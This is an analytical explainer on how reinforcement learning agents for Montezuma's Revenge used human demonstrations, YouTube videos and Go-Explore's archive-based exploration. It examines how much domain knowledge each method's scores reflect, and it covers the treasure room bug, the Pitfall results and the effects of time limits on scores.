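DQfD and the backward algorithm need recordings from the right emulator, with the human's actions or the saved states attached. YouTube videos have neither, and they also differ from the agent's screen in colour, size and proportions, and may have text or a picture of the player on top. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018), Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues handled this by training a network to recognise the same moment of the game in different videos, then rewarding an agent for passing through the moments of one video in order.

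#### Matching moments in different videos

The first network turns four consecutive frames into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Two views of the same situation should get similar embeddings, even if their colours differ. Nobody had labelled which frames matched, so Aytar and colleagues trained the network on two tasks whose answers could be taken from the videos themselves.

In the first task, the network receives two moments from the same video and estimates whether they are 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 or 21–200 frames apart. A logo that stays in the corner throughout doesn't help it tell a short gap from a long one, so it has to represent things that change as the game proceeds, such as the explorer's position.

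In the second task, the network receives a video frame and a snippet of sound and estimates the time between them. The game plays particular sounds when the explorer jumps or picks something up, so this training draws the network's attention to those events. Aytar and colleagues found that parts of the trained network responded to the explorer, the enemies and the inventory, and that the version trained with sound put more emphasis on the key. The agent plays without sound, so it benefits only from what the network learned about the images.

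"Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube" tested its matching by taking a frame from one video, finding the most similar frame in a second video, and then finding the frame in the first video most similar to that one. The match counted as consistent if this led back to the original frame or its immediate neighbour. Training on both tasks together gave consistent matches for 44.2% of frames, compared with 30.5% for comparing pixels directly. On a stricter test with three videos, the figures were 27.5% and 8.4%.

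#### Rewards for passing checkpoints

Aytar and colleagues then placed a checkpoint every 16 frames along a single video. The agent earned a reward by this rule:

imitation reward = 0.5 if φ(agent's screen) · φ(checkpoint) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Here φ is the embedding, centred on zero and scaled to length 1. The product measures how similar the two lists are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. The agent must also collect checkpoints in order. If it last collected checkpoint 40, only 41 or 42 can earn the next reward, so it can skip one checkpoint but cannot jump further ahead or collect the same one repeatedly.

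The ten-minute clips have 9,000 frames, so a checkpoint comes up about once a second. Because they provide frequent rewards, the checkpoints resemble h-DQN's subgoals, but there are hundreds of them, they come in a fixed order, and nobody had to choose which objects, such as ladders or keys, to include.

The agent trained with IMPALA, a reinforcement learning method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. Without a video it never earned a point, and checkpoints based on pixel comparisons did not help. With checkpoints based on the embedding, the agent averaged 37,233 points without the game's own reward and 58,175 with that reward added. Both figures are averages over 200 games with random no-ops, for the best agent in each case. Salimans and Chen list 41,098 for the same method, possibly from an earlier version of the paper.

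The score of 37,233 is strong evidence of how much the video supplied. The agent had no information that keys earn points or that finishing the level was desirable. It scored by following the person in the video, who had scored. Adding the game's reward raised the score by another 21,000 points, or 56%.

The human had worked out where to go and when. The agent had to find the joystick actions, which a video doesn't show, but it only needed to search about a second of play at a time. Aytar and colleagues also added two numbers to the network's input, which measure how close the current screen is to each of the next two checkpoints. The agent presumably needs these numbers, and therefore the video, during testing as well, whereas DQfD and the backward algorithm use recordings only during training.

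Whether the agent surpassed its teacher depends on which video it learned from. The five videos of Montezuma's Revenge have listed scores of 242,900, 72,700, 54,700, 11,900 and 6,100, so the agent's average of 58,175 beats three of them. Aytar and colleagues trained agents on three different players' videos, and all three agents finished the first level. The best agent learned from the player they call expert 1. If expert 1's video is the first in their list, the teacher scored 242,900 and the agent reached about a quarter of that. The agent improved on the timing of some jumps, but the checkpoint reward discourages it from leaving the player's route.

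Aytar and colleagues describe their agent as the first to solve the entire first level. Pohlen and colleagues make almost the same claim for Ape-X DQfD in a paper from the same month.

### How strong is a demonstration as domain knowledge?

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a human solution is "a much stronger form of domain knowledge" than the facts about rooms and keys that they gave to one version of Go-Explore. A recording contains a route, which an agent with only those facts still has to find. Players also draw on what they knew before starting the game. Aytar and colleagues point out that people see immediately that a skull means danger and that a key opens a door.

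The scores of similar agents without human play support this view.

| Method | What the human supplied | Human score | Agent's score | Similar agent without human play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQfD | Five games, with actions and rewards | 32,300 to 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 |
| Ape-X DQfD | The same five games | 32,300 to 34,900 | 29,384 | 2,500 |
| Backward algorithm | One game, with saved emulator states | 71,500 | 74,500 | Not reported |
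| YouTube method | Videos, with no actions or rewards | 6,100 to 242,900 | 58,175 | 0 |

The comparison for Ape-X DQfD is the loosest because the baseline score of 2,500 comes from Ape-X DQN, an earlier agent that ran 360 copies of the game instead of 128 and lacked Ape-X DQfD's changes to rewards and discounting. The closest thing to a baseline for the backward algorithm is Salimans and Chen's estimate that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

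The opposing view is that demonstrations require little human effort. The expert's five games took minutes, and nobody had to analyse the map, write a program to find the explorer or decide which objects mattered. Hester and colleagues and Pohlen and colleagues each used the same procedure and settings for 42 games, changing only the recordings. The object detector in h-DQN had not been shown to work across a similar range of games. The YouTube method used existing recordings, and preparing them involved choosing videos, setting a cropping window and start time for each, and aligning the first frames automatically.

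Hester and colleagues also point out that many systems people would like to automate, such as data centres, have no accurate simulator but do have logs of how somebody ran them before. An agent that ignored those logs would spend millions of steps performing badly on the real system. They accept that DQfD's advantage may seem obvious because it has privileged data, but they reply that recordings are of little use without a suitable algorithm, as the 576 points from pure imitation show.

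Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can play well, so a task that no person can do has no demonstrations to learn from. Salimans and Chen also needed a tool to rewind the game after mistakes, and their method required heavy computation and careful tuning to Montezuma's Revenge.

A demonstration also contains a great deal about one route and almost nothing about the rest of the game. Ecoffet and colleagues make this point about the 71,500-point recording, which ended partway through level 3. The agent that learned from it therefore had no complete example of that level. If it had mastered the level, it could have kept scoring in the near-identical ones that follow. The researchers think the expert's five games probably also ended before level 3 was complete. This is how they explain why Go-Explore, given only information about rooms, keys and levels, outscored every method that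 learned from people.

Recordings of human play were essential to DQfD, but the best agents without them scored in the same range. Count-based exploration, which gives an agent a bonus for screens it has rarely seen, had already reached 3,706 points in one version, and Salimans and Chen list 6,600 for another. When the scores above 29,000 came out, no agent had reached that range without human play.

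A demonstration can take less human effort than a hand-built detector, but it spared the agent more searching than any other human contribution to this game had by 2018. The amount of searching spared matters more when judging a score. A result of 74,500 from a 71,500-point recording shows that an agent can learn to carry out a very long plan and improve on it slightly, but it is little evidence of whether the agent could have found the plan itself.

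### Later uses of recorded play

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* also used the five expert games. Its agent learned by DQfD, but a model trained on people's judgements replaced the game's reward. The human transitions in the agent's memory recorded the expert's actions but not the points they earned.

The backward algorithm had the more direct successor on Montezuma's Revenge, since Go-Explore used it to train networks on routes that a program had found. Two papers from 2026 that aren't about this game also cite the algorithm: *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, on training from varied starting states, and *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*.

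Modified versions of the game could test what an agent learns from a recording. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes modifications that start the explorer at a random position in the room or shuffle the items among rooms. If the key has moved, a player who understands that keys open doors would look for it elsewhere, while an agent that has learned only the demonstrated route would have no reason to.

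## Go-Explore with shrunken screen images

The backward algorithm trains an agent on a recorded game, so somebody first has to play the game well, whereas Go-Explore makes its own recordings. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced two versions of it in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*. One received hand-written information about rooms, keys and levels. The other sorted game situations using only a shrunken image of the screen, and its developers describe it as free of domain knowledge. In the full paper, Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) report that this version averaged 43,763 points, nearly four times the best earlier score by an agent that had not learned from human play.

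### Why the search keeps an archive

Ecoffet and colleagues suspected two faults in agents that earn intrinsic reward for novelty, such as the one by Burda and colleagues, and called one of them detachment. Suppose an agent explores half of one maze, wanders by chance into a second and explores all of it. The explored half of the first maze no longer earns reward, so the agent has no incentive to go back through it to the unexplored half. Its network may also have forgotten the way.

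The other fault, derailment, affects agents that do try to go back. Most agents explore by mixing random actions into what they have learned, including on the return trip. If one action in 100 is random, an agent completes a 300-action route without a random one only about 5% of the time. In a game where a single wrong step can be fatal, it will rarely reach the place it was meant to explore from.

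Go-Explore addresses detachment by keeping every place it has found in an archive. To prevent derailment, it takes random actions only after it has returned to the chosen place.

### One round of the search

The archive starts with a single cell, the opening situation of the game. Go-Explore then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a cell from the archive at random, with some preference for cells it has rarely explored from.
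2. It restores the emulator state saved with that cell.
3. It takes 100 random actions, or fewer if the explorer dies. At each step there is a 95% chance that it repeats the previous action.
4. It adds any new cells it has passed through to the archive, and updates old cells if it has found a better way to reach them.

The repetition in the third step matters because purely random actions tend to cancel out, with a move to the left soon followed by one to the right. With a 95% chance of repeating the previous action, the explorer takes the same action about 20 times in a row on average, or for 1.3 seconds of play, so it can move some distance. All 100 actions together last less than seven seconds. The search uses no neural network.

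For each cell, the archive holds the sequence of actions from the start of the game, the saved emulator state, the score and the length of the sequence. A new sequence replaces the stored one if it scores higher, or scores the same and is shorter.

The preference in the first step comes from a weight for each cell. With the settings Ecoffet and colleagues chose for this game, the weight is approximately:

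weight = 1 + 0.1/√(times chosen) + 0.3/√(times seen)

A small constant added to each count prevents division by zero. A cell seen once and never chosen has a weight of about 4.5. If the search has chosen it once and still seen it only once, the weight is 1.4, and after 100 choices and 10,000 sightings it is 1.01. A new cell is about four times as likely to be chosen as a familiar one, while cells that have been chosen before are almost equally likely to be chosen again. When the search finds a better way to reach a cell, it resets the number of times chosen to zero, which makes the cell a priority again.

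### How a frame becomes a cell

Go-Explore converts each frame to greyscale and shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels. Each new pixel is the average brightness of a patch of about 15 by 26 original pixels. Go-Explore then reduces the brightness scale from 256 levels to eight. If it rounds down, average brightnesses of 70 and 90 both become 2, while 100 becomes 3. Two frames belong to the same cell when all 88 pixels match.

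A small movement of the explorer often leaves every number in the shrunken image unchanged, but a walk across the room changes several. Since the explorer causes much of the change on the screen within a room, the image roughly records where the explorer is. When the explorer picks up a key, it disappears from the room and appears in the inventory display, so the image can also separate situations with and without the key, even though nobody programmed what a key looks like.

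This grouping affects only the search. The network that eventually plays the game receives ordinary screen images and has no access to the cells.

### What the search found

Ecoffet and colleagues ran the exploration phase 100 times, for 1.2 billion game frames each, or about 230 days of play at normal speed. Fifty-seven runs solved level 1, and one of those also solved level 2. The runs reached an average of 35 rooms, compared with 22 for Burda and colleagues' agent, according to Lehman and colleagues. The runs' average score was 57,439 points (95% confidence interval 47,843 to 67,224). They were still finding new cells at a steady rate when they ended, so a longer search would probably have explored further.

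The successful runs took 640 million frames on average to solve the level, or just under 11 hours on one machine with 22 processor cores. Ecoffet and colleagues estimate that replaying the route to each cell, instead of restoring a saved state, would have taken 33 billion frames, about 50 times as many.

The 57,439 points cannot be compared with the scores of trained agents because they come from fixed sequences of actions in a game without randomness.

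### From ten recordings to one network

The robustification phase turns these sequences into a policy that can cope with randomness. Ecoffet and colleagues used the backward algorithm, but it often failed with a single recording, so they modified it to learn from ten at once. The algorithm picks one of the ten recordings at random for each attempt and tracks how far back the starting point has moved in each recording. Training succeeds once the agent can match any one of them from the beginning of the game. The researchers also lowered the success rate required to move a starting point back, from 20% to 10%.

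Go-Explore took one recording from each of the 57 runs that had solved level 1, randomly formed five groups of ten, and left out the remaining seven. All five training runs, one per group, succeeded. Training used sticky actions throughout, plus random no-ops whenever the agent started from the beginning.

The five networks averaged 43,763 points in tests with both kinds of randomness. They solved level 1 in 99.8% of games, and one solved level 2 every time. Since a network can get worse late in training, the researchers saved copies along the way. They tested between 10 and 50 copies from each run, then tested the best one again and reported only the second result, so that a lucky first test wouldn't inflate the score.

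Most of the play behind the final score took place during exploration. Each network needed ten successful searches, which at a success rate of 57% means 17 or 18 searches and about 21 billion frames. Training one network took 4.35 billion frames on average and 2.4 days on 16 graphics processors. Ecoffet and colleagues say training took more computation than exploration, which is true when the comparison is with a single search.

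The score changed several times before it reached 43,763. When Lehman and colleagues announced the method, they reported 35,410 points with random no-ops only, from networks trained on four recordings each. Readers objected to the lack of sticky actions, and when the researchers tested the same networks with them, the average was 19,540. (Their post accidentally swaps this figure with the one for the version with domain knowledge.) After they added sticky actions to the training, the average rose to 33,836. The lowest of these scores is less than half the highest, although none of the changes gave the method more information about the game.

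### Settings tuned on Montezuma's Revenge

According to the paper's abstract, Go-Explore reached its score "without being provided any domain knowledge". The heading above the results makes the narrower claim that there was none "in the cell representation". The narrower claim is more accurate, because some information about the game entered in other ways.

Ecoffet and colleagues chose the image size by grid search, keeping the best of many combinations. They do not report how the rejected combinations scored, so readers cannot tell whether the method works with most sizes or only with a few. The 640 million frames to solve level 1 also do not include any frames used in the grid search.

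Ecoffet and colleagues tuned the formula for choosing cells in the same way, separately for each game. The search over settings gave a small weight to how often a cell had been chosen, a larger one to how often it had been seen, and zero to the number of choices since it last led to something new. This tuning probably added little information about Montezuma's Revenge, because the cells' resulting weights differ by less than a factor of 1.5, apart from the bonus for cells never chosen. Ecoffet and colleagues mention that such preferences did better in early experiments than choosing cells uniformly at random, but they do not give the numbers.

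The image size is the more important of the two. If the patches are too large, a whole room can fall into a few cells, and the archive doesn't record progress inside it. If they are too small, every flicker of the skull creates a new cell, and the archive fills up with near-duplicates. The right size depends on how big the explorer is and how the rooms are drawn, and the grid search found one that suits this game.

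### The treasure room bug

Go-Explore used game knowledge more directly between its two phases, in dealing with the bug that keeps the player in the treasure room. A particular sequence of actions triggers the bug, and new gems then keep appearing for the explorer to collect.

Go-Explore's rule for updating cells makes it very good at exploiting this bug. A route that collects one more gem and ends on a similar-looking screen replaces the stored route to that cell because it scores higher. The next round can start from there and collect another gem. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved level 1, the highest-scoring sequence used the bug. The exploration phase's score of 57,439 therefore probably includes points from many extra gems, which would help explain why the final networks scored less.

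Ecoffet and colleagues removed the affected sequences before training the networks so that the bug would not inflate their results. They discarded every sequence that ended on a lower level than the highest one in the archive. This works because a player caught in the bug can never leave the treasure room, so any sequence that reached level 2 must have avoided the bug on level 1.

Applying the filter requires knowing which level each sequence reached, and the shrunken image does not provide this. The researchers' method of tracking levels, written for the other version of Go-Explore, relies on a map of the game and counts each exit from the treasure room as a new level. They also state in the paper that "knowing the level number constitutes domain knowledge" and give this as the reason the search with shrunken images could not use the level number to avoid the bug. By their own definition,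 they used domain knowledge to choose the recordings. They needed the same information to set aside the 43 runs that had not solved level 1.

It is less clear whether this raised the final score. The filter removed the highest-scoring sequences to make the result more honest. But it also meant that every network learned from recordings in which the agent leaves the treasure room and continues to level 2. Networks trained on recordings of the bug might have collected more gems, or they might have failed because sticky actions disrupted the exact sequence that triggers it. Ecoffet and colleagues did not train any for comparison.

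### No reward in Pitfall

Pitfall is a useful check on the claim because it also shows one room at a time. With the same 11 by 8 images, Go-Explore found only about 22 of Pitfall's 255 rooms and none of its 32 rewards. According to the paper's text, the other settings were also unchanged, but its table lists a different formula for choosing cells in Pitfall. If the table is right, the search failed even after some tuning for Pitfall.

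Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the image may have been too coarse for this game and put too many different situations into the same cell. The search found most of its cells in the first 500 million frames and very few afterwards, which supports this explanation. With 16 brightness levels instead of eight, the search kept finding new cells and reached up to 30 rooms, but then ran out of its 50 gigabytes of memory without earning a reward.

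The other explanation is that Pitfall has rooms in different places that look almost the same. If two screens are identical, the search can't tell them apart at any image size. When the researchers gave the search the room number and the explorer's position instead of an image, it visited all 255 rooms. This shows that the rest of the algorithm could handle Pitfall, but it doesn't show which explanation accounts for more of the failure.

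Soon after the announcement, a commenter on Reddit called the 11-by-8 screen a hack specific to Montezuma's Revenge and asked how it would do in a 3D game. Joost Huizinga, one of the developers, replied that it would probably do poorly. He explained that shrinking the screen needed no domain knowledge in the sense that anyone could apply it to all Atari games, though it probably wouldn't work well on all of them. The team had been surprised by how well it worked on Montezuma's Revenge.

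His definition is reasonable, but it covers only the procedure, not the particular numbers, which did not carry over to the next game the researchers tried.

### Image settings chosen by a formula

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet and colleagues replaced the grid search with a procedure that sets the width, height and number of brightness levels automatically while the search is running. It keeps a sample of up to 10,000 frames that the search has recently encountered. At regular intervals, it proposes new values at random, checks how they would sort the sample into cells and keeps the values with the highest result on this formula:

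O = H / L

H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, and L penalises having too many or too few cells:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ) / log(n)

L = √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells, pᵢ is the share of frames in cell i, and T is the target number of cells, a fixed fraction of the number of frames in the sample. H is 1 when every cell holds the same number of frames and approaches 0 when nearly all of them are in one cell. L is 1 when n equals T and grows as n moves away from T.

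For example, if the sample has 100 frames and the target is 10 cells, four image settings might sort the frames as follows.

| How the settings sort 100 frames | H | L | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cells with 10 frames each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 cells with 50 frames each | 1 | 1.34 | 0.75 |
| 100 cells with 1 frame each | 1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| 10 cells, one with 91 frames and nine with 1 each | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |

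The last row resembles what may have happened in Pitfall, where a single cell could contain many different situations. The third row corresponds to an image so detailed that it fills the memory.

The formula does not use the game's score, so the procedure cannot favour an image size because it leads to keys or gems. The procedure also adapts as the search reaches new rooms, whereas the grid search had to find one size for the whole game. People still chose the target fraction, the sample size and the range of values the procedure usually tries, but they used the same procedure for every game.

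The researchers also replaced the tuned formula for choosing cells with a simpler one, 1/√(times seen + 1), where the count for a cell rises by at most one per stretch of exploration. This favours rarely seen cells much more strongly than the old formula. A cell seen once is about 70 times as likely to be chosen as one seen 10,000 times.

### The results with automatic settings

With these changes, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge under sticky actions, almost exactly the same as before. On Pitfall, where the tuned images had led to no reward, it averaged 6,954, slightly above the average human score of 6,463. The researchers also trained networks for nine other difficult games, and all of them beat the average human. The exploration phase alone found sequences that scored above the average human in all 55 Atari games tested, although three needed a longer search.

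These scores come from the preprint, which directs readers to an updated version in *Nature*. The journal published that version on 24 February 2021, according to UBC Computer Science's *Algorithm uses RL to break high score records on Atari games* (2021). Nature Asia's press summary broadly matches the preprint, reporting four times the previous best score on Montezuma's Revenge and a result above the average human on Pitfall. At least one other number seems to have changed before publication. NVIDIA reports that Go-Explore beat the best earlier algorithms in 85.5% of the 55 games, while the preprint gives 83.6%. The difference is a single game, which does not suggest a large revision.

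The new results largely resolve the objection about tuning, because Go-Explore scored about 43,800 on Montezuma's Revenge without needing a person or a grid search to find the right image size for the game. The Pitfall result also helps decide between the two explanations for the earlier failure. Identical-looking rooms cannot have been the whole problem, because a method that still relied on images alone earned points once it could adjust their size.

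The near-identical scores on Montezuma's Revenge do not isolate the effect of the automatic images, because Ecoffet and colleagues also extended the exploration phase from 1.2 to 2 billion frames and modified the robustification phase. These changes could have offset a loss or a gain from the images. The average exploration scores, 57,439 in 2019 and 24,758 in 2021, are not directly comparable either. The later figure counts only points that a sequence still had at the end of a game, and the earlier one probably includes gems from the treasure room bug.

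The Pitfall score is also only about 6% of the 112,000 points available, and far below Go-Explore's Pitfall score with room numbers. Adjusting the image got the search started but could not show that two similar rooms were in different places.

The results also don't show that the approach works outside games with a fixed, flat view. When the researchers applied Go-Explore to a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf, they wrote the cells by hand instead of using shrunken images. These cells were based on the position of the gripper, whether it was holding the object and whether the object was on the correct shelf. The researchers also used hand-written cells in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall when they tested a version that plays its way back to a cell instead of restoring a saved state.

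## Go-Explore with rooms, keys and levels

With shrunken images, Go-Explore finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of 100 runs and the second in only one. For the version that finished the whole game, Ecoffet and colleagues replaced the images with hand-written cells that recorded where the explorer was and which keys it held. They also wrote their knowledge of keys and levels into the rule for choosing where to explore. In their 2019 paper, networks trained on the results averaged 666,474 points, compared with 43,763 for the image version. Much of that gap arises because the game repeats its later levels, so it is a poor measure of how much the extra knowledge helped.

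### What a cell records

The archive keeps one route to each cell, so the definition of a cell determines which situations the search can tell apart. A hand-written cell is a combination of four facts:

- the explorer's position, on a grid of squares 16 pixels wide and 16 pixels high
- the room
- the level
- the rooms in which the explorer found the keys it is holding

The researchers laid the grid over a frame widened to 320 pixels to match the proportions Atari games were meant to have on a television. On the emulator's own image, each square is 8 pixels wide and 16 tall. The explorer can never enter the top 50 rows of pixels, which leaves about 200 squares in each room.

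Nothing else on the screen affects the cell. If the explorer stands on the same square with the same keys, the search assigns the same cell wherever the skull is.

The fourth fact changed between the first announcement and the paper. In November 2018, Lehman and colleagues described a cell that recorded only how many keys the explorer held. If the explorer can reach a spot with one key, taken from either of two rooms, both situations fall into the same cell and the archive keeps only one of the two routes. The discarded route may have left behind a key that is easier to collect later. Recording where each key came from lets the archive keep both routes.

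The cell does not record which doors are open. The agent in *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* used six of its twelve attributes for the doors. Go-Explore instead uses the score to make up for some of the missing information. Opening a door earns 300 points, so a route that opens one usually replaces a route to the same cell that does not. If two routes open different doors and score the same, the archive keeps the shorter one, even if the other door leads somewhere more useful. The search still finished the game without a complete description of the situation.

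### Reading the facts from the screen

The emulator's memory contains most of this information, but Ecoffet and colleagues wrote short programs to extract it from the picture instead. They wanted to avoid using anything a player could not see, and they had found the memory unreliable. When the explorer changes rooms, the game shows a black screen for a few frames and updates the room number and the explorer's position at different moments. A program that reads the memory during those frames can record a position the explorer never occupied.

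| Part of the cell | Sign on the screen | What a person had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Pixels with a red value of 228 | Only the explorer contains them |
| Room | The explorer jumps from one edge of the screen to the opposite edge | Neighbouring rooms join at their edges |
| Level | The explorer leaves the treasure room | Where the treasure room is, and that leaving it ends the level |
| Keys held | The picture of a key in the inventory | What a key looks like and where the game displays it |

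The program tracks rooms by recording the explorer's movements. If the explorer's position suddenly changes from the far right of the screen to the far left, the program records a move to the room on the right. When the number of keys in the inventory rises, it records that the explorer found a key in the current room.

Deaths complicate this method. An explorer that enters a room from the left and dies on the right reappears on the left, which looks just like a move to the next room. Ecoffet and colleagues could have written code to distinguish the two, but thought it unnecessarily complicated. Instead, they ended each stretch of exploration when the explorer lost a life, so they never had to track the room after a death.

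Ending exploration at the first death ruled out some shortcuts, although the search finished the game without them. Ecoffet and colleagues had argued that the search lost nothing this way, because dying only returns the explorer to a place it has already visited. In 2021, however, they reported that a later version of Go-Explore, which played its way back to cells instead of restoring saved states, learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance.

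Tracking levels required the most knowledge of the game. The rules for moving between rooms are simple enough for a program to follow without a map, but it needs a map to identify the treasure room. The program then counts every exit from that room as the start of a new level.

The programs also needed changes for each game. A red value of 228 also identifies the main character in Pitfall, but Pitfall's underground passages move the player three rooms at a time, and its last room connects to its first. Ecoffet and colleagues had to write both facts into the Pitfall version.

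The network that eventually plays the game receives none of these facts. In the 2021 version, its input is the last four frames in colour, shrunk to 80 by 105 pixels. Knowledge of rooms and keys can influence it only through the recordings it learns from. Leaving out the level number may have helped, since the network could treat the fourth level like the third without being given a number absent from its training.

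### Keys and levels in the selection rule

Lehman and colleagues' announcement presents the domain knowledge only as a different way of defining cells. The 2019 paper shows that the rule for choosing cells also contained a great deal of it. Leaving out a negligible constant, the weight of a cell in the draw is:

weight = 0.1^(M − l) · (1 + 0.3 · a + 0.1 · b + 10 · c)

Here M is the highest level in the archive and l is the level of the cell. The variable a is the number of squares to the left and right of the cell that are missing from the archive, and b is the number missing above and below, so each can be 0, 1 or 2. The variable c is 1 if the archive has no cell at the same spot with more keys, and 0 otherwise.

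Take a cell with one neighbour missing to the side and none missing above or below. Its weight depends mainly on the keys and the level:

| Cell | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level, no cell at the same spot with more keys | 1 + 0.3 + 10 | 11.3 |
| Highest level, another cell at the same spot with more keys | 1 + 0.3 | 1.3 |
| One level back, no cell at the same spot with more keys | 0.1 · 11.3 | 1.13 |
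| Two levels back, no cell at the same spot with more keys | 0.01 · 11.3 | 0.113 |

When the explorer first reaches a spot without holding a key, the cell gets the bonus of 10. If the explorer later returns to that spot with a key, this counts as a new cell, which gets the bonus, and the old cell's weight falls from 11.3 to 1.3. The search then starts from the new cell, where the explorer can open a door, almost nine times as often as from the old one.

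The bonuses for missing neighbours are meant to direct the search to the edge of the area it has covered. They are small by comparison, adding at most 0.8 in total. They can mislead the search, because a square beside a solid wall keeps its bonus for a neighbour the explorer can never reach.

The level factor favors cells in later levels but still allows cells in earlier levels to be chosen. Suppose the archive contains 1,000 cells from level 1 and 10 from level 2, all with the same weight before the level factor is applied. Each level 2 cell is then ten times as likely to be chosen as a level 1 cell, but level 2 as a whole is chosen only 9% of the time. Its share reaches half once it has 100 cells.

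This factor also reduced the effect of the treasure room bug. An explorer caught in the bug stays on its current level, so Go-Explore soon selects cells on the next level more often. None of the highest-scoring sequences from this version used the bug, so Ecoffet and colleagues did not have to filter their recordings.

The selection rule for the image version had included how often the search had seen or chosen each cell. The designers tried the same counts in the new version, but a grid search on Montezuma's Revenge set their weights to zero. That left missing neighbours as the only measure of how well a cell had been explored.

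### The 2021 rule

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet and colleagues kept the key and level preferences but brought back the count of visits:

weight = 0.1^(M − l) · (1/√(n + 1) + (2 − h)/10 + k)

The new terms are n, the number of stretches of exploration in which the search visited the cell, and h, the number of the cell's horizontal neighbours already in the archive. The key bonus k is 1 for the cell with the most keys among those at the same location, and 0 for the others.

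A cell on the highest level with 99 visits, one side neighbour in the archive and the most keys at its spot has a weight of 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.2. Without the key bonus, its weight would be 0.2. With the bonus but one level back, it would be 0.12. The bonus matters less for a cell with only one visit, because the visit term is then about 0.71, which gives weights of 1.81 with the bonus and 0.81 without it.

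Ecoffet and colleagues report that taking neighbouring cells into account when choosing where to explore greatly improved performance on Montezuma's Revenge. On Pitfall, none of the similar rules they tried did substantially better than using visit counts alone. They give no figures for either comparison.

The difference between the games suggests that keys and levels accounted for much of the rule's effect in Montezuma's Revenge. Pitfall has neither, so a similar rule there can use only the neighbours. But Pitfall also differs in other ways, and the researchers do not report a test on Montezuma's Revenge that removed the key bonus while keeping the neighbours. A description of this version that mentions only its cells still leaves out knowledge that had a large effect on the search.

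### Faster exploration and deeper progress

The 2019 experiments allow a direct comparison between the two versions of Go-Explore, although the hand-written version explored for only half as many frames.

| Measure | Shrunken images | Rooms, keys and levels |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration runs | 100 | 50 |
| Game frames per run | 1.2 billion | 600 million |
| Runs that finished level 1 | 57% | 100% |
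| Runs that finished level 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Average frames to finish level 1 | 640 million, successful runs only | 57.6 million |
| Average number of rooms found | 35 | 238 |
| Average exploration score | 57,439 | 148,220 |
| Average score of the final networks | 43,763 | 666,474 |

The hand-written version finished level 1 about 11 times as fast as the image version, in less than an hour on one machine. The true difference is larger, because the image version's average leaves out the 43 runs that had not finished after 1.2 billion frames. Even if all 43 had finished at that point, the average would have been 881 million frames, about 15 times as many as the hand-written version needed.

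Every run with hand-written cells finished at least seven levels, and the average was 9.1. These runs reached the end of level 3 after 173 million frames on average, or just under seven hours. No run with shrunken images got that far.

The count of 238 rooms overstates how many different rooms Go-Explore reached, because a room on level 5 counts separately from the nearly identical room on level 4. The first level has 24 rooms, so if the next two are about the same size, the game has roughly 72 distinct rooms and most of the 238 are repeats.

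The search processed fewer frames when it used knowledge of the game, but it took longer. A full run with hand-written cells took 75 hours, while a run with image-based cells took 27 hours and processed twice as many frames. With hand-written cells, the archive grew much larger and its routes much longer, so the program spent more and more time choosing cells and copying routes. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that better programming would remove much of this extra time.

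The comparison cannot show which part of the knowledge mattered most, because the researchers changed the cells and the selection rule together. They also explored from 1,000 cells at a time instead of 100, so the results measure the combined effect of all three changes.

### Why a gap of 2.6 times became 15

Exploration with hand-written cells scored 2.6 times as high as exploration with image-based cells. After the robustification phase, which trains a network on the sequences that exploration found, the version with hand-written cells scored 15 times as high as the other. The networks had no access to the room and key information in either version, so using it directly cannot explain why the gap grew.

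The recordings used for training explain most of the difference between the image version and the hand-written version. For the image version, the researchers used the highest-scoring recordings that avoided the treasure room bug, which usually ended after level 1. For the hand-written version, they chose recordings that finished level 3 and cut them off there. Five networks each learned from ten of these shortened recordings, and all five training runs succeeded.

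The hand-written version's recordings scored between 35,200 and 51,900 points, a range that includes the 43,763 average of the networks trained without domain knowledge. Their advantage was a complete example of level 3, since every later level is almost the same.

A network that has learned to finish level 3 can finish level 4 and later levels in much the same way. The five networks solved 49.7 levels on average, although no recording went beyond level 3. Their scores work out to about 13,400 points per level, similar to the 11,700 to 17,300 in the recordings. The networks scored more in total because they finished more levels, as they were not much better at collecting points within a level.

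The exploration phase could not benefit from repetition in this way. Each cell included the level number, so the search had to explore every new level by random actions, even when the rooms were the same as in earlier levels. It took 69 million frames to get from the end of level 2 to the end of level 3, and another 69 million to finish level 4, which is nearly identical to level 3.

Robustification therefore raised the hand-written version's score 4.5-fold, from 148,220 to 666,474. The image version's score fell from 57,439 to 43,763, probably in part because of the treasure room bug. As a result, the ratio of the hand-written version's score to the image version's rose from 2.6 to 15.

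Once an agent can repeat a level, a small gain in reliability can roughly double its score without any further exploration, provided the test allows enough time. An agent that fails on one level in 50 completes 49 levels on average before its game ends, and one that fails on one level in 100 completes 99.

### Scores limited by time

The 2019 tests used OpenAI Gym's default limit of 400,000 frames. Many of the networks still had lives left at that point, so their scores partly reflected how quickly they could repeat the levels.

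When Ecoffet and colleagues removed the time limit, their best run scored 18,003,200 points. The agent solved 1,441 levels over 28.7 hours of play at normal speed before losing all its lives. It averaged about 72 seconds and 12,500 points per level. At that pace, it would have finished about 93 levels and scored nearly 1.2 million points within the usual limit. The other 17 million points came from letting the same behaviour continue for longer.

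In 2021, Go-Explore's average score with hand-written cells rose to 1,731,645 under the usual time limit, above the human world record. Among other methods, the best score without domain knowledge was 11,618, about 150 times lower. Without the time limit, one Go-Explore agent often scored over 40 million after 12.5 million frames, or about 58 hours of play.

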